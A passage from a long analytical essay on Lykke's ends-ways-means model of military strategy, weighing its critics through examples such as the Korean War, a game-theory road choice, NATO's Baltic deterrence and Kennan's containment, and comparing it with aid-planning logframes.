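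Those chapters vary a great deal. On Asia, the White House argued that strong military deterrence would create room for tougher economic policy, and that the resulting growth would pay for deterrence over the long term. A critic can dispute this causal claim, for instance by asking whether tariffs on allies would weaken the coalition that deterrence needs. On Europe, the White House mostly listed priorities. One was to cultivate resistance within European countries to their current political course, but the White House did not make clear who would do this or why Europeans would respond as intended.

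The Pentagon organised its own strategy around four efforts: defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to carry more of the burden, and expanding the defence industry. It also addressed the possibility of opponents starting wars in several regions at once, a problem earlier planners had often avoided. Allies would take the main responsibility for their own regions, with more limited American support. European members of NATO would handle Russia, and South Korea would take the lead against North Korea.

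An admirer of the formula can praise both documents for ranking regions and giving up some ambitions, the kind of choice Mihara had found missing in 2012. The reasoning about allies also follows Lykke's advice to change the ways when means are short. A critic can reply that much of the gap remains. NATO members promised in 2025 to raise spending on defence and related security to 5 per cent of their national income, but gave themselves until 2035. If the United States moves forces away from Europe before then, the strategy will rely for some years on means that do not yet exist. In Lykke's terms, this would be using a force developmental strategy as an operational one.

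The deeper doubt is whether the European members of NATO are willing to defend themselves. The Pentagon pointed out that their combined economy is much larger than Russia's, which shows that they could, but not that they will. Some governments may rearm, while others may wait for their neighbours to do so or seek an accommodation with Moscow. Meiser and Nath objected to the idea of pushing responsibility onto others when Schake applied it to the Middle East. Their objection fits here too, although the 2026 strategy gives more reasons for the idea than she did.

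The two documents give mixed evidence on whether the formula produces checklists. The White House asked the three questions openly, and under the same headings it produced a bare inventory, a list of wishes for Europe and a causal argument about Asia. The headings evidently allowed causal reasoning but did not ensure it.

### Permitting, encouraging and causing

Critics of the model tend to treat three claims as one: that it permits checklists, that it encourages them, and that it has caused bad strategies. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

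The model certainly permits checklists. Anyone can write an objective, a slogan such as "build partner capacity" and a budget under the three headings, and Lykke's equation does not rule out the result. His defenders do not really dispute this, and Whitt agrees that a leader who relies too much on the stool and the equation "will artificially constrain her thinking". But the same is true of any framework with headings, including Miller's 19 questions, so this claim alone is not a reason to prefer a different model.

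The claim that the model encourages checklists is plausible, but most of the support for it is testimony. Cavanaugh's senior officer asked for the formula, and *Beyond Ends, Ways, and Means* describes a whole profession that accepts it as an answer. Milevski, in *Western strategy's two logics*, adds a theoretical reason for concern. He separates deciding on a strategy from performing it, and argues that the ends–ways–means model emphasises performance and treats force as an instrument. Planners who think mainly about carrying out a course of action may well spend less time considering whether to choose it.

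Whitt, by contrast, thinks the three terms protect against lists. She argues that strategists who fail to separate ends, ways and means end up naming desirable outcomes and available resources without the mechanism that connects them. Meiser blames the formula for the same bad documents that she attributes to strategists applying it poorly. Examples cannot settle this disagreement, because both explanations fit any example.

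Teaching probably matters too. Before the War College narrowed its course reader, it offered Lykke's version as "a model, not the model", according to the slides that accompany Webb's thesis. So the way a college presents the formula may encourage checklists as much as the formula itself does.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would give officers the same crisis and ask each to write a two-page strategy. One randomly chosen group would get the three headings, another would get only an instruction to explain why the proposed actions should bring about the desired result, and a third would get a blank page. Judges who did not know which group had written each paper would record whether it stated a causal mechanism, whether it considered how that mechanism might fail, and how much of it dealt with resources.

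The experiment needs the blank-page group to show whether the headings help or harm. If officers given the headings explained causes less often than that group, Meiser would be right that the formula does harm. If they explained causes more often than the blank-page group but less often than the group told to do so, Whitt would be right that the headings help, and Meiser would be right that something else helps more. The number of officers required is manageable. For example, if 30 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of another stated a mechanism, about 58 officers in each group would give the researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A war college could also run a cheaper study on its archives by comparing student papers from before and after it stopped assigning Lykke's article, although other parts of the course will have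 changed as well.

The claim that the model caused bad strategies has the least support. Cavanaugh wrote that it has influenced, directly or indirectly, nearly every strategic document the American military produces. If that is true, his charge is harder to prove, because there are almost no American strategies without the formula for comparison. Researchers would have to study armed forces that adopted the model at different dates, or never did, and allow for differences in their wars, power and politics.

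They would also have to heed Miller's warning and judge each strategy apart from its outcome. Historians could provide only what planners knew at the time, remove names and dates where possible, and ask experts to rate the strategy without knowing how the war ended. The experts would need to rate successes as well as failures, because a flaw that is equally common in both doesn't explain why some strategies failed and others succeeded.

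Even a strong correlation would leave open the possibility that cautious, bureaucratic institutions both like formulas and make poor strategy. To rule that out, historians would need to follow individual decisions through drafts, minutes and interviews, looking for doubts about cause and effect that were raised but then dropped because the format had no place for them. The Afghan review is not an example, since Eikenberry's doubts reached the president. Other decisions might provide one, but many of the planning papers for the wars since 2001 are still secret.

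## Opponents and changing goals

A planner who thinks carefully about causes and avoids treating the three terms as a checklist can still go wrong if an opponent responds to the plan or the goal changes after planning has begun. Nothing in Lykke's equation or his stool prompts the planner to consider either possibility. These omissions underlie Cavanaugh's two remaining charges, that the model minimises the adversary and that its "ends" never really end.

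### Two logics

Clausewitz defined war as an act of violence to impose our will on the enemy. Milevski finds in that definition an instrumental logic, that people use violence for a purpose, and an adversarial logic, that they use it against someone who is trying to stop them. He argues that mass violence that lacks either one is something other than war, such as a massacre, and that a strategy for war also needs both.

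In his view, the ends–ways–means model keeps only the instrumental logic. A planner who relies on it can choose a plausible tool but cannot tell whether it will work against resistance. This is good enough for an engineer bridging a river, because the river may flood but does not respond to the engineer's plans.

Neither Lykke's equation nor his stool accounts for what the enemy does next, although his sample objectives include deterring and defeating enemies. Milevski notes that the model also mentions risk, though the risk need not come from anything an enemy does.

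Milevski points out that Liddell Hart and the modern theorist Colin Gray also defined strategy without mentioning an opponent. He thinks the French general André Beaufre did better by defining strategy as a dialectic of two opposing wills that use force to resolve a dispute.

Milevski finds the main alternatives to the model lopsided too. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, covers both logics but not how decisions are carried out. An army can easily execute a good decision badly, a problem that a poker player who decides to raise doesn't face. Operational art, the conduct of campaigns, focuses on beating the enemy and in practice often neglects the political purpose.

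### When a good method becomes a bad one

Edward Luttwak, an American strategist who has advised the Pentagon, built his theory on the opponent's response. Its central idea, which he took from Clausewitz, is that any action in a conflict eventually passes a culminating point and turns into its opposite. He stated this in a footnote to *Strategy: A New Era?* (1989), two lectures he gave at Yale.

In a 2002 talk at the Carnegie Council, Luttwak explained this by contrasting war with business. A company with a good product can usually do better by selling more of it. But a conqueror who repeats a successful method alarms countries that had been neutral, and his defeated enemies find allies. Luttwak said such a conqueror will "unfailingly reach a culminating point of success" and then collapse. A weapon can also become useless because it works too well. If someone invented an antitank weapon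 that no countermeasure could stop, armies would give up tanks, and the inventor's country would have a large stock of weapons without targets.

*The Paradoxes of War*, Steven Postrel's review of Luttwak's book in Reason, describes a more realistic case. During the Cold War, reformers proposed defending Western Europe with large numbers of infantry teams armed with cheap guided missiles. The plan looks well matched in Lykke's terms, since the end was to stop Soviet tanks, a missile could destroy a tank, and NATO could afford plenty of missiles. Luttwak objected that the attacker chooses where to fight. Soviet commanders could mass their tanks against a short stretch of the front and overwhelm the teams there while most of the other teams were elsewhere. NATO could therefore run short of missiles where the Soviets attacked even if it had enough in total.

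"Unfailingly" is too strong, because the Allies overran Germany in 1945 and their victory did not turn into defeat. Luttwak himself said that statesmen can stop short of the culminating point, although success makes stopping very difficult. Postrel, who taught business strategy, also rejected the contrast between war and commerce, because companies fix prices and keep rivals out of markets by anticipating one another's moves. Lykke expected the model to apply equally well outside war, so if Postrel is right, the gap in the model matters there too.

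### An example with two roads

Postrel retells one of Luttwak's simplest examples, in which a general must choose between a good road and a bad one. Some invented numbers show how the opponent's response changes which road the general should take.

An attacker with 100 vehicles wants to reach a town by nightfall. The highway can carry all of them, but a third would break down on the rough forest track. The defender has one strong force and can guard only one route. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the attacker's chance of reaching the town.

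| Attacker's route | Defender guards the highway | Defender guards the track |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 20% | 90% |
| Forest track | 60% | 30% |

By Lykke's standard the highway is the better plan, because the vehicles, the route and the objective fit together and nothing is wasted. It succeeds nine times in ten if the defender is waiting on the track. But the defender can also see from a map that the attacker is likely to choose the highway, and guard it. The highway plan then usually fails, and the track plan usually succeeds even though it wastes a third of the vehicles.

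The track does not remain the better choice either. If the defender comes to expect an attack there and guards it, the highway becomes the good road again. Luttwak emphasises such reversals, but Postrel argues that game theory can show where they settle. With these numbers, the attacker should choose at random, taking the highway with probability 0.3 and the track with probability 0.7. The chance of success is then the same whatever the defender does:

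- If the defender guards the highway: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%
- If the defender guards the track: 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%

The defender can hold the attacker to 48 per cent by guarding the highway with probability 0.6. Neither side could then do better by changing its probabilities, even after learning the other's. The attacker uses the worse road more often than the better one.

Scouts would make the highway even less attractive. If they show the defender which route the column is taking in time to block it, the attacker's chance is 20 per cent on the highway and 30 per cent on the track.

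Real commanders have to guess such numbers and may not know all the enemy's options. Milevski's point about performance also applies, since the 60 per cent depends on how well the drivers cope with the track. But even a rough comparison has to rate each plan against each enemy reply, whereas a planner who checks only how well ends, ways and means match gives each plan a single rating.

Like Miller, Elkus notes that a bad strategy can survive against a worse one, so balance among ends, ways and means is neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

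### Starting from a fixed end

Elkus also objects more broadly to what he calls ends-based rationality, the habit of fixing a goal first and then working back to the ways and means. He thinks it confuses making a strategy with planning how to carry out an existing one. In his view, a strategy can start as a hunch about how to create or exploit an advantage over an opponent, and the strategist may have no idea how it will turn out.

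He also thinks hindsight makes fixed ends look more useful than they are. He quotes Christopher Paparone, a writer on military education, who argues that once people know how a war ended, they can easily see a chain of causes leading to the result, and then expect to plan such a chain in advance.

Elkus sorts problems by how tractable and ambiguous they are, a scheme borrowed from Paparone. Moving forces across an ocean mostly takes calculation, and coordinating a campaign resembles conducting an orchestra. Ends-based reasoning suits both. When allies disagree about what the problem is, however, they have to negotiate, and the goal may emerge as they do. In the hardest cases, causes are so entangled that strategists must keep rethinking the problem and accept a "good enough" result.

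Milevski replies that strategy is fundamentally about consequences, so it would be unworkable if thinking from ends were a mistake. This is a good answer to a complete rejection of ends, which Elkus does not propose. A strategist needs a purpose but may have to change the objective that serves it. For example, a government can want security throughout a war but change its mind several times about which territory it needs to hold.

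Iain King, a former British diplomat writing for the Modern War Institute, makes a related objection, that every "end state" raises the question of what comes next. His example is the "Mission Accomplished" proclamation of May 2003, after American forces had beaten Saddam Hussein's army. King argues that this battlefield victory was only a stage towards a satisfactory relationship with Iraq, which required a political settlement that Iraqis could accept.

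King argues that strategists should adopt political ends that never expire and serve the public interest. Such ends might stop leaders from declaring victory too early, but nobody can use them to calculate how many ships are needed. Planners still need limited objectives for that calculation, and should expect to replace them.

### Korea, 1950–53

American aims in the Korean War changed twice within about a year. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States and its allies in the United Nations (UN) set out to drive the invaders back across the 38th parallel, the line that divided the country. In September General Douglas MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean army, which soon collapsed. President Harry Truman then authorised an advance into the North, and in October the UN General Assembly called for a unified Korea.

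China intervened after American troops crossed the parallel, as it had warned it would. By January 1951 Chinese and North Korean troops had taken Seoul, the southern capital. UN forces recovered the city in March, and by the summer Washington was willing to settle for a ceasefire near the old border.

A planner applying Lykke's model at three points in the war might have recorded the following.

| Date | Ends | Ways | Means | The stool |
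|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1950 | Restore the border at the 38th parallel | Hold the area around the port of Pusan, then counterattack | UN forces still arriving | Tilted, because the means were short |
| October 1950 | Unify Korea | Advance towards the Chinese border | A larger UN army facing a broken enemy | Nearly level |
| July 1951 | An armistice near the 38th parallel | Hold a defensive line and negotiate | A UN army strong enough to hold the line | Nearly level |

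The October 1950 entry would have been badly misleading. It would have shown ends, ways and means in Korea as nearly balanced a few weeks before a Chinese offensive drove the UN army out of the North. The means were ample only as long as China stayed out of the war.

The model might even have encouraged the advance. After Inchon the UN had more force in Korea than it needed to restore the border, and a planner with more means than the ends require can restore the balance by choosing more ambitious ends. The result fits Luttwak's pattern, since the UN's success brought a new and stronger enemy into the war.

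The last two rows show that the aim had shrunk but not why. Rubel (2019), in *Antecedents to Strategy*, explains that China's intervention had ruled out reunification by force, so the United States had to persuade its enemies to stop fighting. He credits President Dwight Eisenhower's nuclear threats with getting the North Koreans to negotiate, but the talks began in July 1951, eighteen months before Eisenhower took office. His threats may have helped to conclude the talks in July 1953, and so may Joseph Stalin's death that March.

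### Adding the opponent and running the model again

The model's defenders can reply that a planner is free to consider the enemy when choosing the ways, as American officers had done for decades. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) describes a US doctrine under which commanders were to choose the course of action with the greatest promise of success in view of the enemy's capabilities.

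In the example of the two roads, a commander following this doctrine would compare the worst result for each route, 20 per cent for the highway and 30 per cent for the track, and take the track. Haywood called the doctrine conservative, and here a random choice would raise the guaranteed chance from 30 to 48 per cent. Even so, the doctrine keeps the commander from counting on the highway being unguarded.

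Lykke probably took this habit for granted, since he expected ways to come out of an estimate of the situation, and officers learned to include the enemy's options in such estimates. This is a better defence of Lykke than of his model, because planners consider the enemy's replies in the estimate, and the three terms only record the choice that follows. A planner without the estimate could fill in all three terms for the highway plan and never mention the defender. Considering the opponent is therefore an addition to the model, though an easy one.

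Like Miller, Gray wanted planners to state their assumptions, and Milevski reports that Gray listed assumptions alongside ends, ways and means. Assumptions about enemies are less stable than assumptions about physical things such as bridges because, as King points out, an adversary will try to defy whatever the planner assumes. For example, the assumption that the defender will guard the highway may stop being true as soon as the defender learns that the attacker is relying on it.

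King also suggests applying the model to the enemy, to work out what the enemy wants and which of its ways or means to disrupt. A planner could then draw two stools, one for each side, but neither would show how one side might change its plan after seeing the other's.

The model's defenders have a stronger case on changing ends, because a planner can apply the model again when the objective changes. In Korea in December 1950, doing so would have revealed a severe mismatch between ends and means and pointed towards a smaller aim, roughly the one Washington eventually chose.

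The model has no rule for when to reassess a strategy. In Korea the warning sign was China's behaviour, which is not an end, a way or a means. Truman's directive of September 1950 did include such a rule, permitting operations in North Korea only if neither China nor the Soviet Union had entered it in force or threatened to. China issued a warning in early October, but American officials dismissed it as a bluff. They had considered the opponent and misjudged him, so a better framework might not have prevented the mistake.

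Running the model repeatedly can also hide failure, because an analyst who is free to rewrite the ends can always report that they match the means. In the entry for July 1951 the ends and means appear to match, yet the Korean War went on for two more years. Planners need to keep a record of the original aim and what was lost by abandoning it.

As a remedy, King proposes starting from a problem, trying several responses, feeding the results quickly into the next round and expanding whatever works. He cites how the Allies learned to combine different arms by 1918, though he admits that this took four years and millions of lives. The method suits problems in which a failed trial does little damage, which was not the case with an advance to the Chinese border.

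### Where the assumptions hold

Milevski quotes a test from the strategist Antulio Echevarria, who says that a competitive environment with an adversary calls for a strategy and that otherwise "a plan will suffice". By that test, Lykke's three terms are complete only for plans, although he offered them as a definition of strategy. Much useful work, however, needs only a plan.

King's example is a known humanitarian crisis. The end is shelter for everyone, the way is for the army to hand out tents, and the means are the tents and whatever else the army needs to deliver them. After an earthquake, the survivors want the shelter, and planners can count how many people still lack it.

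Relief work does not always meet these conditions. American troops went to Somalia in December 1992 to protect food deliveries from armed gangs and militias, and by the following autumn they were hunting a militia leader, Mohamed Farah Aidid. Both the opponent and the goal had changed. The model fits relief work best when nobody gains from making the plan fail and the need stays much the same until the work is done.

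King thinks the annual budget round also suits the model, because the financial year ends on a known date and planners rarely have to respond to an enemy before the next round. The budget round fits the assumption of a fixed end well, but it fits the assumption of a passive world less well because the armed services compete for the same money.

Opponents also matter less when one side is far stronger. Rubel distinguishes definitive force, which settles a dispute without the enemy's cooperation, from coercive force, which works only if the enemy decides to give in. Troops who storm a hill and occupy it have used definitive force. Their commander must still estimate the resistance and consider whether another country might help the enemy, as China did in Korea. But if the attacker is strong enough, the enemy's response no longer affects the choice of plan. Suppose the attacker in the road example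 had a 95 per cent chance of success on an unguarded highway and 85 per cent on a guarded one, while the figures for the track stayed the same. The highway would then be better whatever the defender did, and the best-matched plan would be the right one.

Rubel warns that officers like to believe they are in this position because most of them learned their trade in tactical units, where action and result are closely connected. Admiral Karl Dönitz and his staff promised that German submarines would defeat England. Rubel argues that without an invasion, the submarines could realistically only pressure the British into a negotiated peace, so the plan depended on how Winston Churchill would respond.

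## Strategy as a theory of success

A theory of success is an explanation of why planned actions should cause the desired result. Dönitz, for example, could count the ships his submarines sank, but his plan also needed a reason why the sinkings would make Churchill give in. Several critics of the ends–ways–means model want to put a theory of success at the centre of every strategy, and Meiser would define strategy solely as a theory of success.

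The idea that a strategy is a theory of success predates the dispute over Lykke's model. In 1984 the political scientist Barry Posen defined grand strategy as a state's theory of how it can best "cause" security for itself, a definition that Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank, still uses. In *A Grand Strategy of Restraint*, Posen (2008) added that a grand strategy explains which threats matter most and "why and how the proposed remedies would work". After Obama's West Point speech on Afghanistan, the military historian Eliot Cohen (2009) wrote in *Obama's COIN Toss* that the president had given his objectives and some of the means, but that a strategy also needs priorities, a sequence and a theory of victory: "we will succeed for the following reasons". Colin Gray made the strongest claim, quoted by Hoffman (2020) in *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, that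 strategies simply are theories, "purported explanations of how desired effects can be achieved".

Hoffman prefers "success" to "victory" because a national strategy seldom aims to defeat anyone. The theory of victory in the 1991 Gulf War covered freeing Kuwait, but in his view the war brought no lasting success.

Colonel Steve Heffington, who teaches at the National War College, distinguishes a theory of success from a way, with which it is easily confused. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he writes that the theory explains why a strategy will work, not how. Suppose Chinese aircraft enter Taiwan's air defence zone and the United States responds by sailing an aircraft carrier and its escorts through the Taiwan Strait. The voyage is the way, and the theory is that Beijing will take it as proof of American resolve, making later threats more credible and an attack on Taiwan less likely.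 Once planners have written this theory down, they can ask how China reacted to earlier voyages and whether it might see this one as an empty display.

### Meiser's three theories

In 2024, Meiser turned his earlier definition into a three-part method. He starts from a problem because he finds that goals chosen without one tend to be vague and subjective.

The first part is a theory of the challenge. The planner draws a diagram in which arrows run from root causes to more immediate ("proximate") causes, then to the challenge itself, and finally to the harm it does. Meiser insists on arrows because writers can otherwise hint at a cause without committing to it. The diagram shows where a strategy could act, and he gives an example for each place, but he doesn't count the diagram as part of the strategy.

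| Point of intervention | Meiser's example | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Root causes | The Marshall Plan, American aid that reduced the hunger and poverty thought to help communism spread in Western Europe | Large effect if it works, but deep causes are hard to change |
| Proximate causes | Restricting China's access to the trade and technology that fuelled its rise | Easier to change, but with a weaker effect |
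| The challenge itself | Social distancing to slow the spread of COVID-19 | More predictable, but with little leverage and heavy costs |
| The harm it does | Drone strikes on al-Qaeda | Limits the damage but leaves the source in place |
| A link between two of these | Attacking the regional groups that connected local jihadists to supporters abroad | Works only if the planner has found the right link |

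In the second part, the theory of success, the planner chooses one or more of these points and explains which actions there will achieve which goals, and why. The table helps with this choice, but a diagram of how a problem arose can mislead someone who wants to end it. For example, China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and then spent two decades building factories and training engineers. Restricting its trade now would not remove those factories or engineers. A planner therefore has to ask what keeps a problem going as well as what started it.

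The third part is a theory of failure, in which the planner writes down beforehand how the strategy could go wrong. An action may have less effect than expected, or a different effect. Meiser wants planners to recognise a failure while it is happening and to have a response ready. For the police-training plan in the lawless province, a theory of failure might be that people who fear the police stop reporting crimes. The general would then know to look for further evidence before treating a fall in reported crime as good news.

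None of the three parts requires anyone to count resources, which Meiser considers less important than causes.

### Hoffman's demand for an explicit logic

Hoffman, a researcher at the National Defense University, thinks Meiser correctly identifies what the model lacks but then overcorrects. He argues that a strategy built around ways is as faulty as one built around means, because someone still has to supply the resources. He says he missed the problem too, since his 2014 study of grand strategy praised the coherence of the three-legged stool and left out causation.

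He wants American planners to state their theory of success in the strategy itself and to debate it before anyone acts on it. They should answer the question "How and why does this work?" Leaders too often rely on causal assumptions they have never spelled out, so nobody tests them.

The National Security Strategy of 2017 left its theory of success implicit, and specialists disagreed about what the theory was. Meiser and Nath inferred from the text that the first Trump administration believed military superiority causes national security. They objected that the United States already had a large military lead, and that if it was losing the global competition anyway, it was unclear why a larger lead would help. Hoffman found a different theory in the same document, in which the country would first restore its economic strength and then use a modernised military to preserve security. The officials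 who have to carry out the strategy could probably interpret it in different ways too.

Hoffman's practical advice is less convincing. He adapts a list of nine "causal mechanisms" from the National War College, from informing and negotiating to coercing and destroying, and combines several of them in a sample strategy against Russian aggression. The United States would persuade European allies to raise their readiness, threaten Russia's energy exports, train Ukrainian forces and negotiate over missile defence. These are what the ends–ways–means model already calls ways. Threatening energy exports is a method of coercion, but Hoffman doesn't explain why Russian leaders would care more about the income than about their aims in Ukraine. He partly concedes the point, calling the theory behind such a package "implicit" and saying the planning team must still make it explicit.

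Hoffman also offers fourteen questions for assessing a finished strategy, similar to a set that officials used while writing the 2018 National Defense Strategy. They include Meiser's question of whether the chosen approach has a causal link to the aims, and Lykke's question of whether the strategy can reach its main goals with the resources available. Another is whether the strategy anticipates an adversary's reactions.

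### Jakobsen's tests

Jakobsen (2022), in *Causal Theories of Threat and Success*, thought that these writers had explained the logic well but had not shown planners how to use it. Jakobsen, who works at the Royal Danish Defence Academy, reduces a theory of success to one sentence: if we do X, then Y will happen, because of Z. Planners add the assumptions behind the sentence and the evidence for it. They then check whether the parts follow from one another, which he calls internal validity, and whether history supports them, which he calls external validity. For the second check he borrows seven questions from social science:

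- **Direction:** does X cause Y, or Y cause X?
- **Frequency:** has X often led to Y in comparable cases?
- **Mechanism:** can anyone observe the steps between them?
- **Plausibility:** does the connection make sense?
- **Omitted variables:** could something else be causing both?
- **Strength:** is X necessary for Y, and do other theories support or contradict the claim?
- **Time:** did X come first, and how long before Y?

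Jakobsen applies this to NATO's effort to deter an attack on the Baltic states after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. NATO could station about 5,000 troops in the Baltic states and Poland as a tripwire, too few to stop an invasion but enough to ensure that an attacker would be at war with NATO. Or it could send seven brigades, about 35,000 troops. A RAND Corporation study had concluded that without such a force, Russia could overrun the Baltic states in less than 60 hours.

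| | Tripwire force | Seven brigades |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Russia wants to keep what it has | Russia will expand when it can do so cheaply |
| If | NATO shows it will fight and stops expanding eastwards | NATO can deny Russia a quick victory |
| Then | Russia will not attack | Russia will not attack |
| Because | Russia attacks only to avoid losing territory that shields it, or influence | An attack pays only if victory is quick and cheap |
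| Main risk | Russia overruns the force before help arrives | Russia fears a surprise attack and strikes first |

A planner using the stool could find both options balanced, since they share the same end and each has the forces its concept requires. Jakobsen's version shows that the choice depends on what Russia wants. It doesn't settle the choice, because he finds that both theories are logically consistent and have some historical support. NATO compromised by choosing the tripwire force and backing it with larger reaction forces, mainly because most members did not want to pay for the brigades.

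Writing the theory out also shows that NATO met only one of the tripwire theory's two conditions, a gap Jakobsen does not draw attention to. NATO sent the troops but did not stop admitting members, including Finland in 2023. Jakobsen calls an end to enlargement politically unacceptable. NATO could have sound reasons for refusing to stop, but it could not then rely on the tripwire theory as stated. Checking ends, ways and means would probably not have revealed this, because a promise not to expand requires no troops or money.

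### Containment, stated twice

The American diplomat George Kennan is famous for proposing, in the late 1940s, that the United States should contain the Soviet Union. In the terms of the ends–ways–means model, his approach looks roughly like this:

- **Ends:** keep the Soviet Union from controlling the regions outside its borders that could produce great military power.
- **Ways:** rebuild the economies of Western Europe and Japan, support their governments and deter an attack on them.
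- **Means:** American money, including about $13 billion for the Marshall Plan, together with diplomats, allies and armed forces.

A planner could use this list to ask whether the aid was large enough or the army in Germany too small. But the list gives no reason to think that holding these regions would ever end the contest. Someone who believed the Soviet Union was overtaking the West could accept all of it and conclude that the United States should fight soon, while it still had the advantage.

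Heffington and Hoffman describe the causal claim Kennan added. In Jakobsen's form, the claim is that if the West keeps the key regions and avoids being attacked or undermined, then it will outlast the Soviet Union, because the Soviet system will decay from within while Western societies remain healthier.

The theory gave Washington a reason to wait. Analysts could also check it, since a Soviet economy that kept outgrowing the American one, as it did in the 1950s, would count against it. And it helped set priorities, because a country that could never produce much military power mattered less. Kennan applied this reasoning to Vietnam, telling the Senate in 1966 that he would have seen no reason for the United States to get involved there if it had not been involved already.

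The theory also lasted through several changes of ways and means. Heffington points out that the government never fully carried out Kennan's own version of containment. Less than two years after he proposed it, the policy paper NSC-68 replaced it with one that relied much more on military strength. Eisenhower then tried to save money by threatening nuclear retaliation, and Nixon used diplomacy to buy time after Vietnam. Heffington says Kennan's theory remained the core of American strategy until 1991, but this overstates how long it lasted. By Hoffman's account, Reagan set out to defeat communism rather than contain it. A president who expects pressure to bring the Soviet Union down has a different theory from one who expects it to decay if the West holds firm.

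No one could work out from Kennan's claim how many divisions to keep in West Germany. He and the supporters of NSC-68 could have agreed completely about Soviet decay and still disagreed about the number of divisions, so they would have needed the first list to debate it.

### Testing a theory on a single case

The Soviet Union's collapse is weaker evidence for Kennan's theory than it seems. Historians also point to Reagan's military build-up, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, the fall in oil prices and the war in Afghanistan, and nobody can rerun the Cold War without containment. Planners are in a worse position than historians because, as Gray (2019) argues in *Why Strategy is Different*, only a strategy's later consequences can verify it, and a mistake may take years to become apparent.

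Kennan's theory would also do badly on Jakobsen's tests. More than forty years separate the cause from the effect, and Jakobsen has more confidence in a claim when the gap is short. He also warns planners never to predict beyond the first effects of a military action, because causes in human affairs only make results more likely. The benefit Kennan expected was several steps away. Suppose that American aid had to stabilise Western Europe, that the two sides then had to avoid a major war, and that the Soviet system had to weaken before Western voters tired of the contest. If each step had an 80 per cent chance once the previous one had succeeded, the chance of all three was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Applied strictly, Jakobsen's warning would have ruled out one of the most admired theories of success in American history, so it makes more sense as advice for planning air strikes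 than for grand strategy.

Planners can still test a long theory one link at a time. If aid was supposed to make communism less attractive, support for communist parties should have fallen as Western Europe recovered. In France the Communist Party won about 28 per cent of the vote in November 1946 and still had about 26 per cent in 1951. Such a small drop is poor support for this link, although the party stayed out of government and might have done better without the aid. Officials in 1951 could not tell from these figures whether containment would succeed, but they had a reason to doubt that prosperity alone would win over communist voters.

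Perhaps few officers are equipped for this work. According to *Reason for Victory* (2025), an article on military education, those who write policies and strategies theorise constantly but may never be taught how to assess a theory. This may help explain why Meiser has heard that "theory of success" is now "another meaningless buzzword in defense planning circles".

One of Hoffman's own examples suggests how the term "theory of success" loses its meaning. He credits the 2018 National Defense Strategy with an explicit theory of success and quotes its claim that a more lethal and innovative force, together with strong alliances, "will sustain American influence and ensure favorable balances of power". That claim has a cause and an effect but no explanation of why one would produce the other. If a leading advocate of causal logic accepts it as a theory, a hurried staff officer will too. Jakobsen's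 sentence helps somewhat, because a reader can see at once when the "because" is missing, but a planner can fill it in with a slogan as easily as Lykke's ends, ways or means.

### Replacement or completion?

Whitt (2017) doubts that the critics have abandoned the ends–ways–means model. She finds an end in Posen's definition ("security") and a way ("how to produce"), and cannot imagine a state answering Posen's question without considering its means. She concludes that "Ends-ways-means is not the problem." Other sources support her reading of Posen. MIT's page for his 1984 book, *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, describes grand strategy as a collection of "means and ends", and in 2008 Posen himself expected a grand strategy to guide the use of scarce resources.

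But Whitt does not address the word "theory". A list of ends, ways and means that gives no reason to expect success can meet Lykke's definition of a strategy, but not Posen's.

Most advocates of theories of success want to keep ends, ways and means. Jakobsen builds on a version of the model that already includes assumptions and risk. Heffington now puts diagnosis and the theory of success first in his teaching, but still values work on the three terms. Gray (2012), in *Strategy: Some Notes for a User's Guide*, calls strategy a theory of intended cause and effect, and also says that every definition of it must have coherence between ends, ways and means at its core. A contributor to *Military Strategy Magazine* lists Cohen's theory of victory alongside the three terms.

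Meiser comes closest to replacing the model, yet his theory of success still consists of actions and goals, with a reason connecting them. He leaves out the means, so his method, unlike Lykke's model, cannot be used to check whether they are sufficient. Kennan could have been entirely right about Soviet decay while the United States had too few troops to hold West Germany long enough for that decay to matter.

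A theory of success therefore completes Lykke's three questions by adding a fourth, "why should this work?" But it replaces his claim that a strategy is sound when its parts balance, because planners cannot judge the balance until they have a theory. For example, 5,000 troops in the Baltic region may be enough if Russia only wants to keep what it has, but that force is 30,000 troops too small if Russia is looking for an easy conquest.

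## Comparison with logic models and theories of change

Foreign aid planners had used the logical framework, or logframe, for almost twenty years when Lykke's article appeared. This one-page table sets out a project's aims, activities and assumptions to show why the project should work. Foundations and charities later added the logic model, a chart linking a programme's inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. They also added the theory of change, which explains how and why a programme's activities should lead to its goal and states the assumptions. These tools address causes more directly than the ends–ways–means model does, but their users still complain about box-filling, much as Meiser and Cavanaugh complain about the military formula.

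### The logical framework

In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) hired a Washington consulting firm to study how it evaluated projects. According to Practical Concepts Incorporated's *The Logical Framework* (1979), the firm found that objectives were vague and that managers would not answer for results that depended on events outside their control. Evaluators had no agreed targets, so they argued with project staff about what counted as good. USAID tried the firm's remedy, the logical framework, in 1970 and used it in 30 country programmes over the next two years. Canada's aid agency adopted it worldwide in 1975.

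INTRAC's *The logical framework* (2015) describes the logframe as a military planning tool that NASA developed further. The logframe's designers claimed only to have drawn on science and on the management of large projects such as early satellite launches and the Polaris submarine. That influence came from engineering management and does not connect the logframe with the War College.

The logframe has four rows, which planners read from the bottom up. The firm's main example was a project to help small farmers grow rice.

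| Level | Rice project | Assumption needed to reach the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Small farmers earn more | |
| Purpose | Small farmers grow more rice | The price of rice stays above a set level |
| Outputs | A system for distributing seed and fertiliser, trained farmers, a working credit system | Ten inches of rain fall between May and October |
| Inputs | Money and staff, and the work of building stores and running courses | Farmers are willing to try new methods |

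Each row implies a prediction about the one above it. If the project produces its outputs and the rain falls, farmers should grow more rice. Two more columns list the indicators that show whether the project has reached each level and the sources of evidence for those indicators. One indicator for the purpose was that 30,000 farmers would raise their yields by 50 per cent in two years.

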